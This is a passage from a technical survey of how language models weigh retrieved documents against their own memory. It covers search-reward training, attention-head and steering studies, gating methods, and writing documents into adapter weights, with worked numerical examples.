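Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for relying on memory when memory is enough. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Search-R1, a model trained only to answer correctly with a search engine available, searched for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Subtracting points for each search discourages unnecessary searches, but it can also reward a model for skipping searches it needs.

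IKEA, another method, uses a reward of this general type. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), it trains on a balanced mix of questions that the model can answer alone and questions that require a search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the reward for an attempt with $n$ searches:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{+}\,(1 - n/n_{\max}) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong and } n = 0 \\ r_{-} & \text{if it is wrong and } n > 0 \end{cases}$$

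With $r_+$ at 1 and a maximum of four searches, a right answer earns 1 without searching, 0.75 after one search and nothing after four. A right answer to a question that needs four searches therefore earns no more than a wrong guess from memory.

AdaSearch trains two skills separately, which avoids the need to count searches. First, the model practises answering each question both from memory and with search, and earns a reward for correct answers in each mode. Then it answers every training question from memory several times. If enough of the answers are right, the question is labelled "yes", meaning memory is enough, and otherwise "no". In a second round of training, the model reasons about whether it knows the answer and earns a reward for matching the label. Lin and colleagues report far fewer unnecessary searches than with Search-R1, and only slightly lower accuracy.

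The labels count wrong memories as a reason to search, so this training covers a case that SCOPE mostly leaves out. But like FLARE, it governs only whether the model searches, not what the model does with a page that contradicts its memory. The labels also depend on an answer key from one point in time. A model that correctly names an officeholder during training earns a reward for not searching, and may keep skipping the search after someone else has taken office. To prevent this, the labels would have to mark questions about facts that can change as needing a search even when the model's answer is right.

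## Network components that regulate memory and context

When a model reads a page that contradicts its memory, the two answers compete inside the network. If researchers can find where this happens, they may be able to regulate it by changing only a few components.

### Where the two sources compete

Attention and feed-forward layers both add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, where retrieved evidence competes with what the model already knows. The attention part of each layer has many heads, which can pick out different things because each compares queries and keys separately. When a retrieved page falsely says that Sydney is Australia's capital, some heads raise the score of "Sydney" while feed-forward layers raise the score of "Canberra", and the model gives the answer with the higher total.

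In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Francesco Ortu and colleagues tracked a model's scores for a true and a false answer across its layers. They could shift the balance between the two answers by changing how much attention the model paid to a few words. In the same year, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues reported in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* that some attention heads in later layers, called context heads, bring in the answer from the text, while others, called memory heads, bring in the remembered one. Disabling either kind made models rely more on the other source.

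*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that about ten attention heads were enough to account for answers taken from the text. Feed-forward layers mattered more for answers from memory, and the two sets of components hardly overlapped. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* that models get distracted in long inputs when the heads that control overall attention give too little of it to the relevant passage. A model can therefore fail to use a correction in the text even when its memory doesn't compete with it.

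Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong later found, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), that influential heads often contribute to both answers at once, and that a head's role can switch when the conflict changes slightly. A head that favours memory against a one-sentence claim may favour the text when the same claim appears in a longer passage, so permanently disabling it is risky. Their method, JuICE, runs the model twice and uses the outputs of selected heads from the first run to adjust the second. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), Lou, Hu and colleagues compared JuICE with Jin's method on four models and two sets of questions, and JuICE moved answers further towards memory in all eight cases.

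Feed-forward layers can also affect how a model uses context. Some models split these layers into many "experts" and send each token through only a few. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues found experts that progressively strengthen attention to relevant text. Turning down feed-forward layers can therefore weaken that attention as well as memory.

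### Pushing a model along one direction

A model's internal state at each token is a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list, and researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of it while the model runs. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found one direction that controls whether a model follows the text or its memory. In a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, this preference settled after layer 16, and layer 24 seemed to load the answer from the preferred source. Kawada and Kellis saw a supplied answer take effect at a nearby layer, 25, in Llama-3.1-8B.

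*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses such a direction to make models follow the supplied text. The direction is the model's average state after an instruction, a passage and a question, minus its average state after a question alone. The method adds twice this difference at one layer. On the simplest ConFiQA questions, this raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched the altered text from 35.3% to 70.9%.

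One of their examples shows the drawback of steering. The passage credits John Williams with the score of *Titanic*. The unsteered model answers that James Horner wrote it and points out that the passage is wrong, which is close to the ideal response to a doubtful document. The steered model names Williams, and with another passage it states that the official language of France is Irish.

Lou and colleagues built a direction that works both ways. Let $\bar h_{\text{question}}$ be the model's average state after the question alone and $\bar h_{\text{conflict}}$ its average state after a contradicting passage and the question. They compute

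$$v = \bar h_{\text{question}} - \bar h_{\text{conflict}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

at the layer where the two averages differ most in angle. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards memory and a negative one towards the text.

They learned the direction on one set of questions with swapped names and applied it to others. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B towards memory raised its share of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one set, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. Steering also reduced accuracy when nothing contradicted memory. On questions that the unsteered model always got right, accuracy fell to between 81% and 98% when they pushed towards memory, and to between 86% and 92% when they pushed towards the text.

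The direction also improved scores on more complex tasks, but unevenly. Pushing Llama towards the text raised its score from 62% to 82% on a retrieval test that required it to follow deliberately false documents. With ordinary retrieved pages, the score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%. This smaller gain is the better guide to how much a search assistant would improve.

Much of this direction may just represent the presence of added text. Lou and colleagues also computed a direction from irrelevant passages, which don't contradict anything. On the set where steering worked best, this second direction raised remembered answers from 15.9% to 74.0%. A direction fitted to contradicting passages raised them to 86.5%, so conflict evidently adds something.

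### Signals that the unedited model uses

Steering along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to choose between context and memory. A direction can also predict the choice without causing it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*

The researchers asked simple questions about the colours of things and put a false claim in the prompt. They either asserted the claim ("The grass is definitely purple") or presented it as an unverified rumor, so that only its stated authority differed. At the steering strengths they highlight, adding the authority direction to the rumor prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of false answers from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it from the "definitely" prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%.

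The interventions described so far are ordinary steering. To test whether the model uses the authority direction, Shih and colleagues measured how far each prompt's naturally occurring state lay along it, then swapped the values between the rumor prompt and the "definitely" prompt. They repeated this at eight layers, leaving the rest of the state unchanged at each swap. They had learned the direction from prompts where the claim was true, so it couldn't simply represent a conflict.

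Let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the shares of answers that follow the claim with high and low authority, and let an arrow mark a prompt that received the other's value. Their measure is

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

On average, each exchange closed 34% of the gap in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo, while exchanges along random directions closed almost none. Shih and colleagues report that the exchange reproduces 30% to 68% of the effect of authority, but their formula adds the shifts from both exchanges, so a complete swap of behaviour would score 200%. The models appear to use the direction, but it accounts for a minority of the effect.

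The direction transferred poorly to another task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from colours closed 9%. The values along the direction transferred much better. Shih and colleagues closed 68% of the gap by inserting values from colour prompts along the direction learned from materials. Average values did about as well as values from individual prompts, so the transferred information was probably little more than "high" or "low".

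In a further test, with facts about states and countries, a direction from one domain separated high from low authority almost perfectly in the other. Authority itself shifted 45% to 49% of answers, but exchanging values along this direction at any single layer changed at most about 4%. Researchers could read this signal but not use it to control the model. The result is weaker evidence that the model ignores the signal, because the colour test changed eight layers, and single-layer changes had smaller effects there too.

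These results are compatible with the broad transfer that Lou and colleagues report. Lou's direction separates prompts with a contradicting passage from prompts without one, while Shih's separates two ways of presenting the same claim. Lou and colleagues also chose the strength of their intervention to get the result they wanted, whereas Shih and colleagues used only values that the model had produced itself. A direction can therefore be useful for controlling a model on many tasks even if the model uses different directions when no one intervenes.

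### Turning memory down everywhere

*ParamMute* (2025) makes a lasting change to the network. It identifies feed-forward layers that are unusually active when a model contradicts its supplied text, reduces their contribution, and trains the model further to use the text. In simplified form, an affected layer computes

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\text{FFN}(h), \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

where $\text{FFN}(h)$ is what the layer would normally add.

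Suppose one layer determines the model's answer to a question about Australia's capital. Attention gives "Sydney" a lead of 1.5 and the feed-forward part gives "Canberra" a lead of 2, so Canberra wins by 0.5. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces the feed-forward lead, which comes from memory, to 1, so Sydney wins by 0.5. If the model had remembered Sydney and the page had named Canberra, the same setting would have corrected the error.

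*ParamMute* reports better agreement with the text on ConFiQA and on a new benchmark where memory conflicts with accurate evidence. That is useful for sources such as a staff handbook. But the new benchmark has no false documents, and ConFiQA counts false answers as correct, so neither penalises harmful overrides. The method builds override-by-default into the network, which reduces failed updates but removes some protection against false text.

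It may also give up other abilities, because the layers store more than facts that conflict with documents. *Resonant Context Anchoring* (2026) avoids that risk by strengthening the signal from the text instead. It reports no loss of general language ability, but its method favours the text just as consistently.

### Telling the model about the conflict

Instead of favouring either source, a system can measure the conflict and pass the result to the model. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, call their version of this Transparent Conflict Resolution, or TCR. It supplies three numbers:

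- semantic match, or whether the passage is about the same thing as the question;
- factual consistency, or whether the two agree on the facts;
- self-answerability, or whether the model seems able to answer from memory.

Ye and colleagues trained two small networks, called encoders, on facts from the database Wikidata. Each fact came with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement. The semantic encoder learns to place both the paraphrase and the contradiction near the original fact, while the factual encoder learns to place only the paraphrase there. "Canberra is Australia's capital" and "Sydney is Australia's capital" should therefore be close together for the semantic encoder and far apart for the factual encoder.

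Another small network turns the three numbers into a vector. The system places this vector and 20 learned vectors before the question, where they work like an instruction that doesn't correspond to any words. The language model's weights stay fixed.

Compared with ordinary prompting, TCR cut the rate at which misleading text overrode the model's memory by 29.3 percentage points and raised the rate of recovery from gaps in memory by 21.4 points. Steering a model towards one source can't reduce both kinds of error. On Natural Questions, with only the top Google result as evidence, TCR beat Astute RAG by 3.6 points.

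Still, like the divergence that AdaCAD measures, a conflict signal doesn't show whether the passage or the model's memory is right. The factual consistency formula also compares the passage with the question, and "What is the capital of Australia?" makes no claim that a passage could contradict. Only self-answerability reflects the model's memory, and a model can seem able to answer a question even when it holds a common misconception about the answer.

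Ye and colleagues derive how much bad retrieval raises the error rate. If $\rho$ is the share of bad retrievals, $\alpha$ the share of those that the detector misses and $\gamma$ its rate of false alarms, the increase is

$$\Delta = (1-\rho)\gamma(\beta - \varepsilon) + \rho\big[(1-\alpha)\beta + \alpha\zeta - \varepsilon\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate with good retrieval and no alarm, $\zeta$ the rate when the detector misses a bad retrieval, and $\beta$ the rate after an alarm. They conclude that it is crucial for the detector to miss few conflicts, but only if $\beta$ is about as low as $\varepsilon$.

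A detector of bad retrievals helps only if the model answers well after an alarm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 30% of retrievals are bad, and the model errs 10% of the time with good retrievals and 60% of the time with undetected bad ones. Without a detector, bad retrievals raise the overall error rate from 10% to 25%. With a detector that misses 10% of bad retrievals and raises false alarms on 10% of good ones, the error rate is about 13% if the model errs 15% of the time after an alarm. If the model guesses between two answers after each alarm and is wrong half the time, the error rate is about 25%, the same as without a detector.

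### A weight between two distributions

The simplest gate that settles the choice itself is a weighted average. In 2019 Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced nearest-neighbour language models, which go through a collection of text and store the model's internal state at each position along with the word that came next. While generating an answer, the system finds the stored states closest to the current one. Their next words form a second probability distribution, and closer matches count for more. The system then mixes it with the model's own:

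$$p = (1-g)\,p_{\text{memory}} + g\,p_{\text{retrieval}}$$

Suppose memory gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.1, while retrieval gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. B wins when

$$0.1(1-g) + 0.9g > 0.8(1-g) + 0.1g$$

which simplifies to $g > 0.7/1.5$, or about 0.47.

| Weight on retrieval | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.275 | 0.70 |

The resulting probabilities always lie between those of the two sources, whereas context-aware decoding can go beyond the document's own probabilities. Khandelwal's system uses one fixed weight for every word. If two questions produce these same distributions, and A is right for one and B for the other, the system must get one wrong.

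A learned gate can set the weight separately for each word:

$$g_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's internal state at word $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If questions about officeholders often needed new evidence during training, the gate might learn to output 0.9 for an officeholder, so that B leads by 0.82 to 0.17, and 0.1 for a stable fact, so that A leads by 0.73 to 0.18.

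Whether it learns this depends on its training data. Training raises $g$ when retrieval gave the correct word a higher probability than memory did, and lowers $g$ when memory gave it a higher probability. If retrieval is always right in training, the best weight is always 1. If retrieval is right in 80% of examples with the distributions above, and nothing in $h_t$ separates them from the other 20%, the best weight is about 0.89, which makes B the most probable word in every example, including those where it is wrong.

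Choosing word by word also creates a new risk of mixing the two sources. If memory gives a date as 3 May 1979 and a document gives 8 June 1978, a gate that switches between words could produce 3 May 1978, which neither source supports. Both distributions depend on the words already written, which should make such hybrids less common, but the formula doesn't rule them out.

### A gate on every feed-forward layer

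Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, put the gate inside the network. Their method, which Shih and colleagues cite under the earlier name SHIFT, has the same basic form as *ParamMute*, but the multiplier changes with the input. At each layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the gate computes

$$\alpha_t^\ell = 2\,\sigma(w_\ell \cdot h_t^\ell + b_\ell)$$

and the feed-forward part then adds

$$\alpha_t^\ell\,\text{FFN}^\ell(h_t^\ell)$$

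to the residual stream. The factor of 2 lets the gate strengthen memory as well as weaken it. Before training, $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are zero, so every gate is exactly 1 and the model behaves as before.

In the simplified example, attention gave Sydney a lead of 1.5 and memory gave Canberra a lead of 2. If $w_\ell \cdot h_t^\ell + b_\ell$ is −1, the gate is 0.54 and Sydney wins by about 0.4. If it is +1, the gate is 1.46 and Canberra wins by about 1.4. A real answer depends on many layers, each with its own gate.

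Each gate has only one weight for every number in the state, plus $b_\ell$, so the gates add only about 131,000 parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.0016% of the model. Training changes only these parameters.

Nobody knows the right gate settings in advance, so Li and colleagues train with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at a question. An attempt earns points for the required format and for a correct answer. The training examples cover both errors:

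1. The model answers each question five times without any text. If at least three answers agree, that answer counts as its memory.
2. If the remembered answer is wrong, the example includes a passage that supports the right one.
3. If the remembered answer is right, the example includes a retrieved passage that resembles the question but doesn't contain that answer.

For Qwen3-8B, this produced 7,216 training examples where the model should follow the text and 7,049 where it should rely on its memory. The prompt also warns that the text may be wrong.

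The table averages the F1 scores of Qwen3-8B over six sets of questions:

| Which source is right | Ordinary retrieval | Knowledgeable-R1 | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Only memory | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 |
| Only the text | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.1 |

SPARK preserved many more correct memories, with almost no loss in cases where only the text was right (the last row). Simply strengthening memory would have worsened results in those cases. However, SPARK didn't improve them either, although such cases made up about half of its training examples.

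On three of the question sets, the small Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9 with ordinary retrieval, 60.2 with a simpler version that used one fixed setting per layer, and 69.1 with the full method. The gates therefore needed to respond to the input. Rewarding only the correct format, with no reward for right answers, raised the score to 65.2, so more than half of the small model's gain came without any training signal about which source was right. With the 8B model, the whole gain on these sets was less than one point.

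The gates only slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 74.8% to 74.7%, and the 1.7B model's fell by 1.2 points, compared with 5.1 points when Li and colleagues retrained all of its weights.

### Engram, where the gate controls stored patterns

Some new models contain a component that looks up information and scales it with a gate, but doesn't retrieve documents. One example is Engram, introduced in 2026. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses it. Engram uses the last two or three tokens, such as those in "Eiffel Tower", to find an entry in a large table, then multiplies the entry by a gate and adds the result to the residual stream.

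The model learns the entries in this table during training, along with its other weights, so they are parametric knowledge. The gate uses the surrounding text and can reduce the influence of an entry that doesn't fit, but it doesn't measure whether a web page is reliable. If an entry associates Australia's capital with Canberra and a retrieved page gives Sydney, the model still has an ordinary conflict between context and memory. An adapter trained on a retrieved document would be harder to classify, because its content comes from outside the model but is stored in weights.

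Engram is still relevant to retrieval, since adding memory can affect how well a model finds facts in its input. Yang and colleagues point out that one gate per entry can't separate the senses of a phrase like "the bank". Their design builds each entry from shared components and gates every component separately. They trained models with 1 billion parameters, not counting the tables, and tested how well the models found a fact planted in a long text. On the hardest version of this test, an ordinary transformer scored 25.7%, their reproduction of Engram 16.6% and their own design 44.2%. The models were small, and Yang and colleagues were comparing a rival design with theirs, so the result may not hold for DeepSeek's model.

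### Reliability or surface cues

SPARK's gates respond to something that differs between the two kinds of training example. A simple classifier given only the gate settings can partly predict whether memory or the text is right. With one question of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But the gates may have learned to recognise whether a passage contains an answer, not whether the answer is true. In the examples where the model should rely on memory, the passage only has to lack the remembered answer and doesn't have to contain anything false. One test question is which football club, based at Old Trafford, Joe Ford played for, and the passage is about a different footballer, Peter Ford. Another is who won Mexico's presidential election in 2000. Its passage describes the peaceful transfer of power that year and how Congress blocked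 Fox's reforms, which supports the correct answer, Vicente Fox. Li and colleagues treat this passage as misleading, apparently because it lacks his full name.

The results on ConFiQA, where the passages give clear but usually false answers, fit this explanation. SPARK raised Qwen3-8B's score on all three parts of the benchmark, with the largest rise from 21.3% to 30.3%. The gates that helped the model keep to its memory when passages were unhelpful therefore also made it somewhat more likely to repeat false answers from the passages.

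A model's internal signal of authority isn't a dependable guide to truth either. A hoax can be worded as firmly as a true statement, even though it is reasonable to trust firm statements more than rumors. In Shih and colleagues' questions about countries, the difference between high and low authority changed 45% of answers, but only 12% after they added redundant sentences that left the facts unchanged. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. A gate that relied on this signal would depend partly on how much other text was in the prompt.

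A gate could learn to track reliability more closely if its input included each passage's publisher, date and origin, because the model might know which publishers are usually right. Researchers could test this by pairing true and false passages that have the same style and length and answer the question directly, using subjects and publishers absent from training. They would also need questions on which the model's memory is confidently wrong, since a gate can otherwise do well by following the model's confidence. Even then, if a true passage and a false one were identical in every respect the model can observe, no gate could tell them apart, and the system would have to search for more evidence.

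## Writing retrieved documents into the weights

Parametric RAG turns each document into a small set of extra weights and loads those weights when it retrieves the document for a question, instead of putting the text in the model's input. The model should then answer as if it had learned the document in training.

In *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Su, Yan and colleagues (2025) proposed writing retrieved documents into a model's weights because they expect models to use knowledge stored there better than text in their input. If they are right, a correction that has no effect as text on a web page might change the model's answers once it is written into the weights, but a false claim might do so just as easily.

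### From a document to an adapter

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question:

1. The model rewrites the document in different words.
2. It writes three questions about the document, with answers.
3. Engineers join the rewritten document to each question and its answer, and train a low-rank adapter on the result.
4. They store one adapter for each document.

When a question arrives, a keyword search picks three documents. The system adds their adapters to the model, which answers with only the question in its prompt. The system then removes the adapters, whereas knowledge editing permanently changes what a model states about a fact.

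The first two steps matter because a model trained only on the raw text may learn to repeat it without being able to answer questions about it. Scores fell when Su, Yan and colleagues skipped both steps, and skipping the questions lowered them more than skipping the rewriting did.

For a feed-forward weight matrix $W$ and $k$ retrieved documents, the update is

$$W' = W + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} A_j B_j^{\top}$$

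where $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the two thin matrices trained on document $j$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. In Llama 3 8B, one such $W$ has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 58.7 million numbers. With a rank of 2, $A_j$ and $B_j$ together have 36,864, about one 1,600th as many.

Su, Yan and colleagues put the total at 2.36 million numbers, or 4.72 MB, per document, counting two matrices per layer. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count three for models of this design, which would bring the total to 3.54 million numbers, or 7.1 MB. A 100-word passage stored as text takes up less than a kilobyte.

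Every document in the sum has the same coefficient, $\alpha$, even if the search returns both an official notice and a hoax.

### What adapters carry and what they lose

The first results looked very good. Su, Yan and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B scored an F1 of 22.8 on HotpotQA with the documents as text, 35.6 with the documents encoded in adapters, and 45.6 with both.

Part of that advantage came from the scoring, because F1 penalises extra words and models with adapters give shorter answers. For example, when Tang and colleagues asked what the singer Tamar Braxton fractured in an accident, the model with the text answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" and scored 0.33. The model with the adapter answered "her nose" and scored 1.

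They therefore repeated the comparison with another model judging whether each answer was correct. They also wrote 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, which the tested models couldn't have seen in training, and supplied the right passages directly. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Questions | Model | No documents | Text | Adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older sets | Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0% | 28.0% | 25.6% | 30.6% |
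| Four older sets | Qwen2.5 7B | 27.9% | 31.3% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| 2025 news | Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 64.2% | 13.5% | 71.2% |
| 2025 news | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% | 69.8% | 20.3% | 77.2% |

On the news questions, the document text raised Qwen's accuracy by 54 points and the adapters raised it by 4.5, so most of what the documents contained had not reached the weights. The news questions are a better test of this than the older sets, which use Wikipedia passages that the models had probably read in training. On the older sets, an adapter may only have to strengthen what a model has already partly learned.

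Larger adapters do much better. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, used a rank of 64 instead of 2 and trained each adapter to reproduce the probabilities the model gives when the document is in its input. They tested Qwen3-8B on material it didn't know, including fictional patient records and company earnings reports. The average score was 24.9 with no document, 64.5 with the right document's adapter and 73.6 with its text in the input. The adapters delivered about four-fifths of the gain from the text, so small adapters and light training probably explain much of the loss in the news test.

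Combining documents remained a serious problem. When Rakotonirina and colleagues averaged the adapters of three retrieved documents instead of using one, accuracy on the earnings reports fell from 34.5% to 4.9%, and the score on technical-support questions fell from 57.4 to 23.5. Performance held up as the number of documents grew when their text was placed in the input. It also held up with Cartridges, a method that stores each document as keys and values for the attention layers to read.

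#### Why both together do best

Tang and colleagues found that text and adapters together beat text alone on nearly every test. They attribute this mainly to knowledge of the documents, which helps the model find and combine the relevant parts of the text.

In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles, then swapped the adapters between articles. With the article in the input, an adapter trained on an unrelated article gave 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave. Without the article, on sentences with a missing fact to fill in, it gave 2%. Most of the benefit with the text present therefore came from a general skill at pulling answers out of a passage, which any of the adapters could supply.

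The training format may encourage this. Parametric RAG trains on a question and answer that follow the document, so an adapter can do well by learning to find the answer in the document. *FCPRAG* (2026) also trains on questions without the passage, to get the content stored in the weights. But training on questions alone is not enough. In Pulici and colleagues' experiment, adapters trained without the article's text recalled 13 points less of it than the unmodified model did.

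Tang and colleagues tried to rule out the general-skill explanation by training a single adapter on questions about many documents. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B scored 67.3% with text alone, 73.0% with text and this general adapter, and 80.7% with text and the documents' own adapters, which favours their account. But on another set, the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 47.3% with the general adapter and 40.0% with the documents' own, which contradicts their statement that the general adapter always does worse. Document content seems to help in some cases, but by much less than it appears from the combined scores.

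#### Time and preparation

Su, Yan and colleagues describe their method as 29% to 36% faster than ordinary retrieval. On one set of questions, answering took 2.34 seconds, compared with 3.03 for ordinary retrieval, but merging and loading the adapters took another 0.32, so the total saving was about 12%. Using both the retrieved text and the adapters took 3.40 seconds in total. Tang and colleagues report that in busy services, constantly swapping adapters makes the method slower than ordinary retrieval.

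Preparing a document takes about as much computation as processing a text 12 times as long. If each question saves the model from reading three documents, the savings match that computation after about four questions per document. Most web pages will never attract that many, since about 97% get no visitors from Google, according to a figure cited by Su, Yan and colleagues. They suggest preparing only popular documents, which would reduce the computation but leave out new and obscure pages, where a model most needs the help.

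### Cheaper adapters and unequal weights

DyPRAG, a 2025 successor, avoids storing an adapter for every document. A second network produces the adapter when needed from the model's internal summary of the document. This network needs ready-made adapters only as training examples.

When Tang and colleagues tested the published version on the 2025 news, it did about as well as using no documents, with Llama 3.2 1B scoring 9.2% with it and 8.5% without. The adapters for two passages were almost identical even when the passages came from unrelated articles, so the network was probably producing much the same adapter for every passage.

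Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*, share a small pool of adapters among all documents instead. Their method, Poly-PRAG, learns how much of each shared adapter a document needs. If $\alpha_i$ is the document's weight for adapter $i$, its update is

$$\Delta W = s\left(\sum_i \alpha_i A^{(i)}\right)\left(\sum_i \alpha_i B^{(i)}\right)^{\top}$$

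with $s$ a fixed scale. For one set of questions and Llama 3 8B, this cut storage from 24 GB to 218 MB. On a smaller model it cut preparation from 15.2 to 4.8 seconds per document and answering from 0.56 to 0.40 seconds. The average F1 with Llama 3 8B was 42.7, against 41.6 for separate adapters and 31.2 for text, though the scoring again favours short answers.

Replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered that average to 35.5. With equal weights, every document activates the same mixture, so the model can no longer distinguish between documents. The drop is therefore not evidence that documents deserve different amounts of trust. The learned weights also reflect how well a mixture reproduces a document's own questions and answers, and a hoax about the president can score as well on that as an accurate report.

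*Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) comes closer to weighing documents against each other. It trains one adapter for the skill of answering questions and a separate one for each document's content, then adds the skill adapter only once. It can weight the document adapters equally or by retrieval score, though that score measures a document's relevance rather than its truth.

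### Memories that outlast the question

Two proposals from late 2026 keep the new weights after the question is answered. In *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a text, writes questions for which the text might be useful, and answers them with the text in view. Training then adds units to the feed-forward layers until the model gives nearly the same answers, with similar internal states, without the text.

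Zhang and colleagues made 50 factual changes in sequence to a 14-billion-parameter model. Afterwards, the model kept 88.9% of the improvement it had shown with the texts in its input, and 99.8% of its performance on other tests. ROME, the best of the older editing methods, kept 28.5% of the improvement. Without rehearsal of earlier questions, accuracy on earlier facts fell to 40.5% after 25 more changes, compared with over 96% with rehearsal.

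The model had still integrated the new facts less well than the figures suggest. It answered 95.3% of direct questions about them correctly, but only 49.4% of questions that required a further inference. For example, a model that learns a company has moved its headquarters may name the new city but misidentify which country's law applies there.

The study also tested Doc-to-LoRA, a newer network that produces adapters directly. Doc-to-LoRA did better than DyPRAG's results would suggest. On one Qwen3 model, it recovered 95% of the improvement from a single fact, but only 24% when given a batch.

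ResMem, which Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, introduced, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate memory network beside it. During training, one copy of the model reads retrieved passages and another doesn't. The memory learns a correction that brings the second copy's predictions close to the first's. At answer time there is no search, and the logits are

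$$z = z_{\text{model}} + \gamma\, s_{\text{memory}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction.

Han and colleagues derive when this overrides the original model. Suppose the model prefers one token by a log-odds margin of $m_B$, and the training target prefers another by $m_T$. If the memory has learned its target perfectly, the answer switches when

$$\gamma\, m_T > (1-\gamma)\, m_B$$

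They chose a $\gamma$ of 0.3. If the model favours Canberra over Sydney by 20 to 1, $m_B$ is about 3, so $m_T$ has to exceed 7, which means the target would have to favour Sydney by about 1,100 to 1. At this setting, the model's confident answers are hard to change, whether right or wrong.

Across 38,627 questions, ResMem corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right ones wrong, a net gain of only 0.84 percentage points over the unmodified model. An earlier memory network, trained to imitate a retriever without reference to the model's own predictions, corrected 633 and made 482 wrong. When Han and colleagues gave both designs the same training targets, ResMem preserved more correct answers (96.1% against 94.1%) but corrected fewer wrong ones (1.5% against 2.3%). ResMem's new way of combining the memory network with the model therefore mostly protects answers the model already had right,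 and its additional corrections came from better training targets.

Cortex and ResMem both use training to copy how a model behaves when the text is in its context. Training can therefore preserve the model's judgement if it would have rejected a false page, but writes the false answer into the weights if the model would have followed it. Neither method checks the text first, and Zhang and colleagues describe validation as a separate problem.

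### Selective trust or a hidden override

The best argument that adapters allow more selective use of evidence is that each one is a separate object with an adjustable strength. Imagine that memory favours Canberra over Sydney by 2, that the adapter from an accurate page adds 1 to that lead, and that the adapter from a hoax subtracts 4. The equal sum puts Sydney ahead by 1. Halving the weight of the hoax puts Canberra ahead by 1. (Effects in a real network don't add up this neatly.)

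A system can also answer with and without each adapter and compare the results, much as TrustMargin compares an answer from memory with one from text. If a document turns out to be false, the system can delete that document's adapter.

Most of this is also possible with text, since a system can leave a page out or compare answers with and without it. Adapters add an adjustable weight, but none of the methods so far sets it by how likely a document is to be true. Halving the weight of every doubtful page would also weaken true corrections from unfamiliar sources.

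Writing documents into the weights removes information that the model could have used to judge the evidence. A page in the input can show its publisher and date, and the model can quote it. A prompt can also warn that several articles share one source, or tell the model to ignore a claim, and both instructions worked well on some models in the earlier experiments. Once an adapter has changed the weights, there is no passage for such instructions to refer to, and asking a question without documents no longer shows what the original model remembered.

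Citation gets harder for the same reason. The system can still list the three documents it loaded, but because it has added their matrices together, finding out which one produced a claim would mean removing each in turn and repeating the question. Inspecting an adapter's weights helps little, because they indicate roughly what a document is about but not what it claims. Pulici and colleagues found that 71% of an adapter's nearest neighbours came from articles in the same field, compared with 16% by chance.

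Adapters are also a poor fit when the model should present both conflicting claims, as it should for the leaflet with the misprinted dose. If the leaflet is part of the weights, the model may answer 50 mg without mentioning the conflict.

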